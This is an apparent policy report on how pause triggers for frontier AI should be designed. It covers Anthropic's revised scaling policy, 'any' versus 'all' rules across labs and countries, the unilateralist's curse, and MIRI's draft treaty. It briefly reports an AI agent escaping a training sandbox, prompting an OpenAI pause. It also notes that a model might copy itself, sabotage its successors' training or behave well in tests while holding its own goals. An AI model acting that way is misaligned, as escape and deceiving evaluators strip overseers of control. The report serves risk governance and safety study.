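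### The case that Appendix A leaves out

The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that no scenario in the policy covers a strong competitor with worse safeguards when Anthropic has no significant lead. The blogger considers this case the most likely and expects Anthropic to go ahead as long as it thinks its own safeguards are sufficiently better.

Since version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic's text has included two partial answers: the commitments do not prevent the company from acting cautiously in other circumstances, and it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the commitments don't cover. These statements preserve Anthropic's existing freedom to pause but don't oblige it to.

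If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its models add little to that risk, it must explain the decision in one of its regular risk reports. In the report, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, describe how the comparison affected the decision, and list what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Most reports need approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

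These steps would make a decision to proceed visible, at least after the fact, and give two more bodies the power to stop it. They also resemble OpenAI's condition of public acknowledgement. But they don't set a standard that the decision has to meet. In its recommendations, Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, and as thezvi observes, Anthropic presumably judges whether its own argument is strong. The company accepts part of this criticism, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are adequate.

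### What a lone pause would achieve

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

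The math of first crossings gives this argument some support. Suppose Anthropic and six rivals are similar labs whose crossing dates have a standard deviation of six months. On average, the second lab then crosses about 3.6 months after the first. If the leader stops just before the threshold and never resumes, it postpones the first crossing by that much, while a stop by any one of the other six doesn't change the date. A leader far ahead of the rest could postpone it by more than a year, so Appendix A at least imposes its duty to delay in the case where a delay would postpone the first crossing the most.

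The calculation covers only the date of the first crossing. For accidents and loss of control, each weakly guarded model adds to the danger, so a pause by any company would help a little. A pause could also influence other companies and governments. GovAI argues that a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that it took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the collective action that Anthropic complains is missing. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would not have the same effect.

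Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, expects such a signal to be seen as a false alarm, and expects some developers close behind to use the pause to try to overtake. He does not rule out a lone pause in future but thinks the right circumstances depend too much on politics and the state of the evidence for anyone to specify them in advance. A commitment written too early could force a company to make a major sacrifice that nobody, by then, thought was a good idea.

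Karnofsky also considers the old commitments unrealistic. Anthropic's leadership thought that its models might well cross the next thresholds within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff had to choose between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements. Ambitious goals that they could reach, however, had produced results such as better defences against misuse. The new policy therefore includes a public roadmap of such goals, though Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments".

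Karnofsky describes the commitments in Appendix A as mainly a signal of Anthropic's intentions, because the company can't easily find out how good its competitors' safeguards are or what their unreleased models can do. That description is fair, since the rules would seldom apply, but it also means they can't replace the pause commitment they appeared alongside.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

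Much of the criticism is about the change itself more than the new policy's content. In a companion post, thezvi argues that people chose jobs and decided whether to support Anthropic believing that the company had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Thezvi also reproduces an exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

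Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision and included an exception for careless rivals. GovAI agrees that the exception made the commitments conditional in principle, but notes that it was in a footnote and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that many statements by the company and its staff in 2023 and 2024 had sounded much firmer than version 3, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas still considers the new policy an improvement. Even Habryka called the old policy unworkable, but maintained that people who break promises should be held accountable.

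GovAI's view became more favourable as its researchers studied the text. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and really pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. The researchers preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

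This is a reasonable conclusion about honesty, but it leaves open what happens to safeguards. thezvi expects other companies' conduct to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company would do as well as its competitors or better "if all of our competitors are transparently doing the right thing". On that wording, one competitor that isn't transparent would release Anthropic from that commitment. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise slowly with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

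GovAI also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their commitments, without adopting the reports and roadmap that Anthropic had added. The weakened pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute found in July are consistent with this, but Anthropic's revision may not have caused them.

GovAI also objected that a company which blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its chief executive's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside each company, along with limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

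In the same essay, Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise makes no exception for what competitors do, and it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes. It is hard to reconcile with the policy's argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

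## Triggers that involve many countries

Anthropic's promise to stop depends on what one company believes, while an international trigger can depend on many governments. Each country can have up to three roles. It can meet the trigger's condition, for example when a lab on its territory trains a model above an agreed threshold. It can judge whether anyone has met the condition. It can also hold a veto, so that nothing happens until it consents.

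"Any" and "all" have different effects in each role.

| Role | If one country is enough | If it takes every country |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | The trigger fires at the first crossing | It fires at the last crossing |
| Judging | The most easily alarmed country sets it off | It fires only when the most sceptical country agrees |
| Consenting | The most willing country can start the response | One refusal blocks the response |

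A rule that combines "any" in the first two roles with "all" in the third can produce frequent false alarms and still usually fail to respond to a real crossing. Suppose ten countries independently watch for a crossing, each has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, and all ten must approve any response. At least one will raise a false alarm in about 65% of years. If a crossing is real and each country independently has a 90% chance of approving a response, all ten will approve only about 35% of the time.

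### Counting countries in the 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance that divided the spread of a new influenza virus into phases, up to phase 6, a pandemic. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in the general population of at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions. Phase 6 also required such outbreaks in at least one country in another region, so outbreaks in three of WHO's 193 member countries could be enough to reach it.

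Requiring outbreaks in three countries instead of one delays a trigger less than one might expect, because there are so many countries where an outbreak could happen. If countries' outbreak dates were independent and followed a bell curve, the first would come about 2.7 standard deviations before the average date and the third about 2.2. Real outbreaks aren't independent, since they spread from one country to the next, but a rule that requires three countries out of 193 still fires long before a typical country has an outbreak.

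WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June 2009, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases of a new H1N1 virus. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said the same day that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered fully. Later estimates put deaths in the pandemic's first year at about 150,000 to 575,000, but it was still far milder than the one many governments had planned for.

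The virus really had spread between regions, so the crossing was real. But the phases measured how far a virus had spread and not how severe it was, and some governments had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. Britain and other countries had asked WHO in May to consider severity before raising the phase. In 2013 WHO issued new guidance that separated its global phases from national measures and told countries to assess their own risk. An AI trigger that counted the countries with a model above some compute threshold could fail in the same way, because it would measure how far large models had spread and not how dangerous they were.

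### The 44 countries of the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite problem, because any one of 44 countries can keep it from taking effect. Under Article XIV, it takes effect 180 days after all the countries named in Annex 2 have ratified it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force.

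Even willing countries would find such a condition hard to meet. If each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only 10%. Each would need a 98.4% chance of ratifying to make the overall chance even. Countries can also withdraw a ratification, as Russia did in November 2023. That raised the number of the 44 without a ratification in place from eight, including the United States and China, to nine.

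The Conference on Disarmament, which drafted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, decides by consensus. India blocked the text there in August 1996, partly because it objected to being on the list of countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India could no longer block adoption, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. Article XIV allows the countries that have ratified to hold conferences on how to speed up the process, but they cannot waive the requirement that every listed country ratify.

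The treaty has had effects without being in force. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and from June 1998 to the end of 2024 North Korea was the only country known to have carried out nuclear test explosions. An agreement can still establish a norm and a way to check compliance even if its trigger never fires. But the missing consents still matter, because the treaty's on-site inspections can't begin until it is in force.

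### One country's complaint against Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let each participant judge for itself whether another was failing to meet its commitments. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions, but paragraph 11 allowed any participating state to notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

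Any of the Council's five permanent members can normally block new sanctions with a veto. Under this design, any of them could also bring the old sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted. One country's judgement could start the process, and Iran's allies could not use a veto to stop it.

Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was not keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned after 30 days. Russia and China rejected the notice as invalid. Countries had also disagreed in 2020 over who could give notice. The United States, which had left the deal in 2018, tried to start the same process, but most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant.

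The rule did not fire early, even though one country could trigger it. The Europeans waited six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's enrichment limit in July 2019, and acted only weeks before their power to do so was due to expire. They had little doubt about the facts, because Iran was by then enriching uranium to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%. Under an "any" rule, a judge that can act alone may still wait if it expects to bear the consequences.

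### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why well-meaning decision-makers can act too often. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the harms, so it releases the particles and cools the planet. That country has the most favourable estimate of the twenty, so it is also the most likely to have overestimated the net benefit.

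In their model, N agents share the same goal but don't know the true value V of an action. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, one agent wrongly takes a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V). By the "any" formula, the chance that at least one of N does so is

1 − F(−V)^N.

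Suppose that shutting down a foreign data centre would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1, and that governments estimate this value with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each government would wrongly favour the shutdown 16% of the time. If any one of five governments can order it, the chance that at least one does is 58%, and with twenty governments it is 97%. A majority vote among the five would approve it only about 3% of the time.

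No government in this example is selfish or biased, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. As more governments join, the average estimate becomes more accurate, but the highest estimate, which determines whether the trigger fires, moves further above the truth. As with labs' tests, shared errors would weaken the effect, for example if all the governments relied on the same intelligence report.

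The same calculation applies to vetoes with the sign reversed. If a shutdown has a value of +1 and all of five governments must consent, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. With 44 governments, the number the test ban requires, the chance that all consent is about 1 in 2,000. Bostrom and colleagues include treaty ratification and Security Council vetoes among these "spoiler" cases, though they acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest differences over the common good.

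Their remedy is a principle of conformity. Agents who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the bias in the group. They can start by sharing their evidence, but this may be impractical or fail to produce agreement. They can also require a more favourable estimate before acting. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. Each of two agents should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for 1.

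Agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing law, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that only the tallest member may decide would remove the bias, although that person could still be wrong. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the suspension held until the Asilomar conference the following February. National law helps less with international decisions, because the country that views an action most favourably is also the most likely to permit it.

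Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that people who acted against the majority have often been right. For example, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, would presumably have voted against publishing them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the vote could include people outside the group able to act. The objection is a stronger argument against suppressing warnings than against restraining action. If only one government believes a lab has crossed a threshold, it can share its evidence so that others can check it before anyone shuts anything down.

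### Whether knowing about the curse removes it

The model assumes that agents act on their own estimates without considering what others' inaction implies. A rational government would reason that its decision matters only if nobody else acts. If fourteen other equally well-informed governments all hold back, they probably have evidence against acting, so the government should hold back too. But if every government always reasoned this way, all of them would hold back whatever their evidence, and nobody could learn anything from their restraint, so each should then trust its own evidence.

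One stable solution is for a government with favourable evidence to act only some of the time. Suppose each of fifteen governments has evidence that is right 75% of the time, an action is equally likely to be good or harmful, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they all follow their evidence, a harmful action has a 99% chance of being taken by at least one of them. If each government with favourable evidence instead acts about 15% of the time, that chance falls to 43%, but there is now an 18% chance that no government takes a good action.

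Rational adjustment therefore removes the near-certainty of a mistake, but the adjusted group is still wrong 30% of the time overall, compared with 25% for one government deciding for everyone and less than 2% for a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated the objection. They compare the adjustment to auction bidders bidding less because the winner has probably overestimated the prize's value, but they doubt that people can usually carry out the reasoning.

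Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often make the curse harmless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. International negotiations also force governments to share information before they act. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. There is little data on rare disasters, so estimates depend on theory and differ more between countries, which makes the most extreme estimate more extreme.

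The malaria example suggests designing a trigger so that any country's alarm leads to a careful investigation. Letting any country raise an alarm does little harm in that case, but it is dangerous if the next step is an attack.

### Experiments on unilateral decisions

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people behave when any member of a group can impose an outcome on the rest. Its eight experiments had 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies had another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Members of each group shared a goal but had different information.

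Baldava's *Unilateralist* reproduces one of the games as a computer model. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player receives a private hint pointing to one box, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on B, in which case everyone gets B.

A player should demand a more reliable hint in a larger group. If all players reason this way, the right cutoff is about 74% in a group of three and 96% in a group of forty. In Baldava's approximation of how people really played, the average cutoff was about 76% for three players and 77% for forty, so players hardly adjusted to the size of the group. If all forty players used a cutoff of 77%, they would wrongly open box B 89% of the time when the reward was in A, compared with 6% of the time if they used 96%.

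Lewis and colleagues found that people often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better on their own information, even when others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes kept them from imposing an outcome that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people imposed outcomes too often. They did so less when only a few people could impose an outcome and they knew the stakes were high, because they feared being responsible.

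Often only a few governments decide on an international response, and they know the stakes are high. The long European delay over Iran fits this exception. But the experiments tested individuals, and a government can share responsibility among ministers and advisers or believe that voters will reward it for acting.

### Who could halt a training run under MIRI's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A shared technical body would monitor these runs and could pause any whose results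 it found alarming.

Requiring every country's consent is cautious here because consent is needed for the dangerous activity, not for the response to it. If two countries' inspectors each independently recognise 80% of dangerous runs, only 4% of those runs get past both. However, more harmless runs are also refused. If each country wrongly refuses 10% of them, again independently, 19% don't go ahead.

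The technical body can order a pause on its own, so adding countries to the coalition doesn't increase the number of false alarms. But the members of the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can veto the body's decisions. If one member's veto is enough to cancel a pause, a member can restart a paused run in its own country.

The same weakness affects surprise inspections, which any signatory may request but the Council must approve unanimously. With the United States and China as its two members, either could block an inspection of its own facilities. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave this decision to a majority of a fifteen-member council, so no country could block an inspection alone. That version was more permissive about the runs themselves, because a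 planned run was automatically approved if the agency didn't respond to the report of it or ask for more time within 30 days.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues prefer a small council because an agreement is easier to change when fewer countries have to agree, and because they think it reflects where power over AI lies. The draft partly makes up for the Council's vetoes by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence services to check compliance. That could reveal a violation without an inspection, but a country that relies on secret sources may struggle to convince others.

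### Acting against a country outside the agreement

A pact between two countries does not cover every country that could cross the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They consider even one superintelligence anywhere unacceptable, so they want enforcement against every country, including those that never signed.

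Article XII of the draft allows signatories to act against any state or group when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. They can begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans, and in extreme cases use targeted cyber or military attacks. Except in an emergency, a country must try the alternatives before using force. If it does use force, it must explain its reasons publicly, limit the damage to others and stop once the dangerous activity stops.

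This comes close to an "any" rule for judging, combined with the most severe response in the agreement. If 100 signatories each had an independent 1% chance per year of wrongly finding the evidence credible, there would be a 63% chance each year that at least one did. But few countries could carry out such an attack. If five could, the chance would be about 5% a year, or 40% over ten years. Some of them might also have other reasons to attack a rival's data centre, which the model of well-meaning agents leaves out.

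The draft's definitions make such a finding easier, because AI development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a country that trained a similar model could meet the definition without trying to build superintelligence.

The Executive Council reviews whether cyber and military actions were necessary and proportionate. Reviewing an attack afterward might deter careless attacks but can't undo a mistaken one. Reviewing it beforehand would follow the principle of conformity more closely, but would give the United States and China a veto, including over action against their allies. The choice depends on how quickly a rogue project could become dangerous. Governments would have time to compare evidence if it took months, but if it took days, even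 the five days that the draft gives a signatory to answer an inquiry might be too long. Sanctions suit a single country's judgement better, since other countries can decline to join and the country that imposed them can lift them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less restrictive arrangement. A developer that crossed a compute threshold would face audits of its models, security and management, but would not automatically have to stop development. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

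The effect of that power depends on how the network votes. Scholefield and colleagues list seven places that had set up such institutes or similar bodies: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a safe model unacceptable and an 80% chance of recognising a dangerous one. If any of the seven can order a pause, there is a 30% chance that a safe model will be paused. If all seven must agree, there is only a 21% chance that a dangerous model will be. China is not among the seven, so the network would also need a way to include it.

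The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their main thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. More countries can cross a lower threshold. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only one international laboratory may train models. Only that laboratory would be authorised to cross the higher threshold, so members would not race to cross it first, though a secret project could still cross it earlier.

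Scholefield and colleagues also describe a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, since passing a biology test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. One example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI could do the work. Evidence that persuades everyone is especially valuable under an "all" rule. If it raised each of ten countries' chance of consenting from 90% to 99%, the chance that all ten consented would rise from 35% to 90%.

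### "Pacing the Frontier" and the staff pledge

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

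The statement sets no threshold that a lab or country could cross to trigger a slowdown, names no one to judge whether it has been crossed, and doesn't list the countries that would have to consent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi considers this a strength, because people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "may need". Leaving out a threshold made it easier to collect signatures, but the signatories have not agreed on what evidence would justify a slowdown, which is where governments are most likely to disagree.

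The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The insiders' statement acknowledges that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. Dean Ball, a signatory at OpenAI, responded to a similar concern by saying that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Only two countries would then need to consent, as in MIRI's draft.

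*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge with a trigger that depends on employees' consent. Each signatory would stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed. The proposal doesn't set either number. A website would show how many had signed at each lab, without naming the labs, and would keep signatories' names secret unless the pledge took effect.

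The pledge follows an "all" rule across labs, so it takes effect only if every lab reaches a minimum number of participants, N. If each of the seven proposed labs had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be a 21% chance that all seven did. Two of the seven, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and their staff might face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. If those two labs each had only a 20% chance, the pledge would have about a 1% chance of taking effect. Leaving them out would raise this to 33%, but they could then carry on while the others stopped, and the author asks whether Western researchers would still take part.

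"Pacing the Frontier" gives a rough idea of the support available. On the first day it had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind, according to a count that thezvi quotes. xAI, which the pledge also counts, was missing. If xAI were missing from the pledge too, the pledge would not be triggered, however many people signed at the other labs. Walking out is also much harder than signing a statement. Researchers on H-1B visas, for instance, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

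The author thinks the pledge could be useful even if it never took effect, because the public counts would show how many researchers were willing to risk their careers. If few signed, that would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself. This second inference is weaker, because researchers who wanted a slowdown might not sign if they doubted that the other labs would join.

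## Choosing a trigger to fit the harm and the cost of error

An "any" trigger suits some harms much better than others. A pledge that never takes effect is useless against a danger that one lab can create alone, but halting every lab because of a faulty test is expensive. Which mistake is worse depends on how the harm comes about, how long the response takes to prepare, and how much damage each kind of error does.

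### The case for acting at the first crossing

The case for responding as soon as one lab crosses a threshold has four premises:

- One system above the threshold is enough to cause the harm.
- The reported crossing is real.
- The response takes so long to prepare that waiting for more labs to cross would make it late.
- Responding to a false crossing costs less than responding late to a true one.

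Advice on biological weapons fits this argument fairly well. If attackers can use or steal one model that could guide a novice through building a weapon, they don't need another. Preparation is also slow. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, recalls hearing that a small developer might have to take its whole team of 30 off research to meet stricter security requirements. Whether any company can keep a determined state from stealing its models is still in dispute. The argument's doubtful premise is that a model has really crossed the threshold, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have had to choose safeguards without knowing whether their own models had. Whether a false alarm does less harm than a delay depends on the response, because adding filters at one lab is far less disruptive than halting work at every lab.

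A trigger that fires when the first model crosses a threshold is poorly suited to gradual job loss. If the threshold is the ability to do most of an accountant's work, the first model to reach it will put few accountants out of work, because employers still have to buy it, trust it and reorganise around it. The harm builds up over years and across every system in use, so governments can track it in employment figures. Retraining schemes and changes to unemployment insurance take time to prepare, which is a reason to start planning at the first crossing. But a government that responds a few months late can make up some of the loss with backdated payments, so it can wait for a lasting change in the figures before spending heavily.

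Choosing a trigger for loss of control is harder. A single system might be enough to cause it if it could copy itself or sabotage the training of its successors, and the harm from responding late might be irreversible. But the evidence is poor, because a model with its own goals could behave well in tests. Painter gives a reason to prepare early for AI that can automate AI research: a developer with such a system can no longer put an upper bound on what its models will soon be able to do, so it can't rule out the other dangers.

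OpenAI has already responded to one warning of this kind. According to Constantin, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it). The escape was real, so the only doubt was how much danger it implied. OpenAI reports that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which it bore alone. An "any" trigger with a collective response would have placed a similar burden on every lab, including those whose agents had not escaped.

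### The worst lab, the most capable lab and the total

Whether one system is enough depends on how harm adds up across labs. For some harms, only the most capable lab matters. The danger from AI that speeds up its own development, for instance, begins with the first lab to build it. For others, such as job loss or accidents, the total matters because each further system adds to the harm. Deliberate misuse may depend mostly on the lab with the weakest safeguards, if attackers can find and switch to the least protected model that is capable enough for their purpose. Anthropic makes a similar worst-actor argument when it warns that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

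Suppose the five invented labs from the start of this report, A to E, each have a fifth of the market, and only D has weak safeguards.

| What the harm depends on | Example | When the danger begins |
|---|---|---|
| The most capable lab | AI that speeds up its own development | March 2027, when A crosses |
| The total over all labs | Job loss, once labs with half the market have crossed | June 2028, when C crosses |
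| The worst-guarded lab | Weapons advice to anyone who asks | May 2029, when D crosses |

An "any" trigger based on capability alone fires in March 2027 in all three cases. That is on time for self-accelerating AI, 15 months early for job loss and 26 months early for weapons advice.

For weapons advice, a drafter could add a second condition, so that the trigger fires only when a lab has both the capability and inadequate safeguards. This would remove most of the 26 months, but someone would have to judge each lab's safeguards, which outsiders do badly. The condition would also have to cover security. If thieves copied A's model in April 2027, they could remove its safeguards, and the danger would begin two years before D crossed.

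### How likely a crossing must be

The premises about real crossings and the cost of mistakes combine into one rule. Let q be the probability that a reported crossing is real, F the cost of responding to a false one, and M the cost of failing to respond to a true one. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F from false alarms, and not responding has an expected cost of q × M from misses. Responding is therefore better when

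q/(1 − q) > F/M.

The left side is the odds that the crossing is real. M must be the harm the response would prevent minus the cost of the response, because the response has that cost even when the crossing is real.

Suppose a true crossing has a 10% chance of leading to $100 billion in damage if nobody responds, and that a response would prevent it. The expected benefit of responding to a true crossing is then $10 billion. A cheap response, with tighter filters at one lab and a second test by outsiders, might cost $20 million. F is then $20 million and M is $9.98 billion, so the response is worthwhile if the probability that the crossing is true exceeds 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499. In the earlier example with 120 tests a year, even the least reliable reports easily meet that standard, since 6% of them were true.

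A pause at every lab might cost $8 billion. M then falls to $2 billion, so to justify the pause, the odds that the crossing is real must be better than 4 to 1, a probability of more than 80%. When one of the 120 tests involved a true crossing, a single positive result was true only 40% of the time, but two positive results with unrelated errors were true 98% of the time. One positive result would therefore be enough to justify the filters, but the pause would require a second one with unrelated errors.

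Waiting for the second result is also risky. Suppose the retest takes a month and, if the crossing is real, the harm has a 10% chance of becoming unavoidable in that time. At a 40% probability of a real crossing, the expected harm from waiting is $400 million, while an immediate pause would waste an expected $4.8 billion, so waiting is better. If thieves could copy the model within a day, the chance of unavoidable harm would be far higher, and the lab should secure the model before anyone repeats the test.

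These conclusions depend heavily on the estimate of harm. If the possible damage were $1 trillion, a probability of only 8% would justify the same pause. If the damage stayed at $100 billion and the pause cost $12 billion, even certainty wouldn't justify it. Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgements behind any such threshold: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of precautions, and how to treat uncertainty about both. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these judgements.

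Regulators in other industries have set numerical risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a British nuclear standard under which a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI risk estimates are much less reliable, so the researchers recommend using a risk limit to help decide where to set a capability threshold, then relying mainly on that threshold for decisions.

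### The dispute over what a wrong pause costs

People who agree on a test result can still disagree on whether to act, because they put different values on F. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. On this view, F includes any ground lost during the pause as well as the delay in AI's benefits. Leicht prefers "pacing", or adjusting the speed of development to what security and institutions can handle.

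Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, a pause has much of its value even when no lab has crossed a threshold, so F is small or even negative and there is no reason to wait for a trigger.

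Better tests will not settle this disagreement, which is mostly about politics and how long safety research will take. The disagreement explains why a rule with a mild response is easier to agree on. Leicht and Lifland could both accept a second test and faster preparation after a first crossing, whatever they think of a halt.

### Nine designs compared

The table compares ways to make a trigger more reliable. It assumes ten labs with independent test errors, where each lab's test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a crossing and an 80% chance of detecting a true one. The misses column gives the chance that the first lab's true crossing fails to set off the response, ignoring the possibility that a false alarm at another lab sets it off anyway. The delays are based on the earlier figures of a six-month spread in crossing dates, a test error of half a doubling and a doubling time of 3.6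 months.

| Design | False firing if no lab has crossed | First crossing missed | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Any", with no adjustment | 40% | 20% | None |
| Adjusted threshold (0.5% error per lab) | 4.9% | 54% | 1.7 months |
| 2-of-10 | 8.6% | Always, until a second lab crosses | About 3 months |
| 3-of-10 | 1.2% | Always, until a third lab crosses | About 5 months |
| Independent repetition | 2.5% | 36% | Time for a second test |
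| Persistence over two rounds, three months apart | 2.5% to 40% | 20% to 36% | 3 months |
| Only the three labs closest to the largest model | 14% | 20% if the first lab is one of the three, otherwise always | None for those three |
| One named lab | 5% | 92% | About 9 months |
| Alert at 10% error, action after a retest at 5% | 65% for the alert, 4.9% for the action | 11% for the alert, 29% for the action | None for the alert, time for a retest before the action |

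The adjusted threshold and the alert followed by action have the same chance of a false response, but the adjusted threshold misses the first crossing nearly twice as often. A higher threshold reduces false responses by discarding moderately strong results, whereas a retest adds new information. Retesting need not cost much, because if no lab had crossed, an average of only one lab per round would need a retest.

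Independent repetition also produces fewer false firings than a 2-of-10 rule, and it doesn't require a second dangerous model to exist. The figures for 2-of-10 and 3-of-10 are the least reliable in the table, because a flaw in a shared benchmark affects every lab that uses it.

Persistence works well when errors change from one round to the next, as they do in monthly employment figures. It does almost nothing about leaked answers, because a model that has memorised a test will pass it again three months later. The table therefore gives a range for false firings, with the low figure applying when errors in the two rounds are unrelated and the high figure when they are identical.

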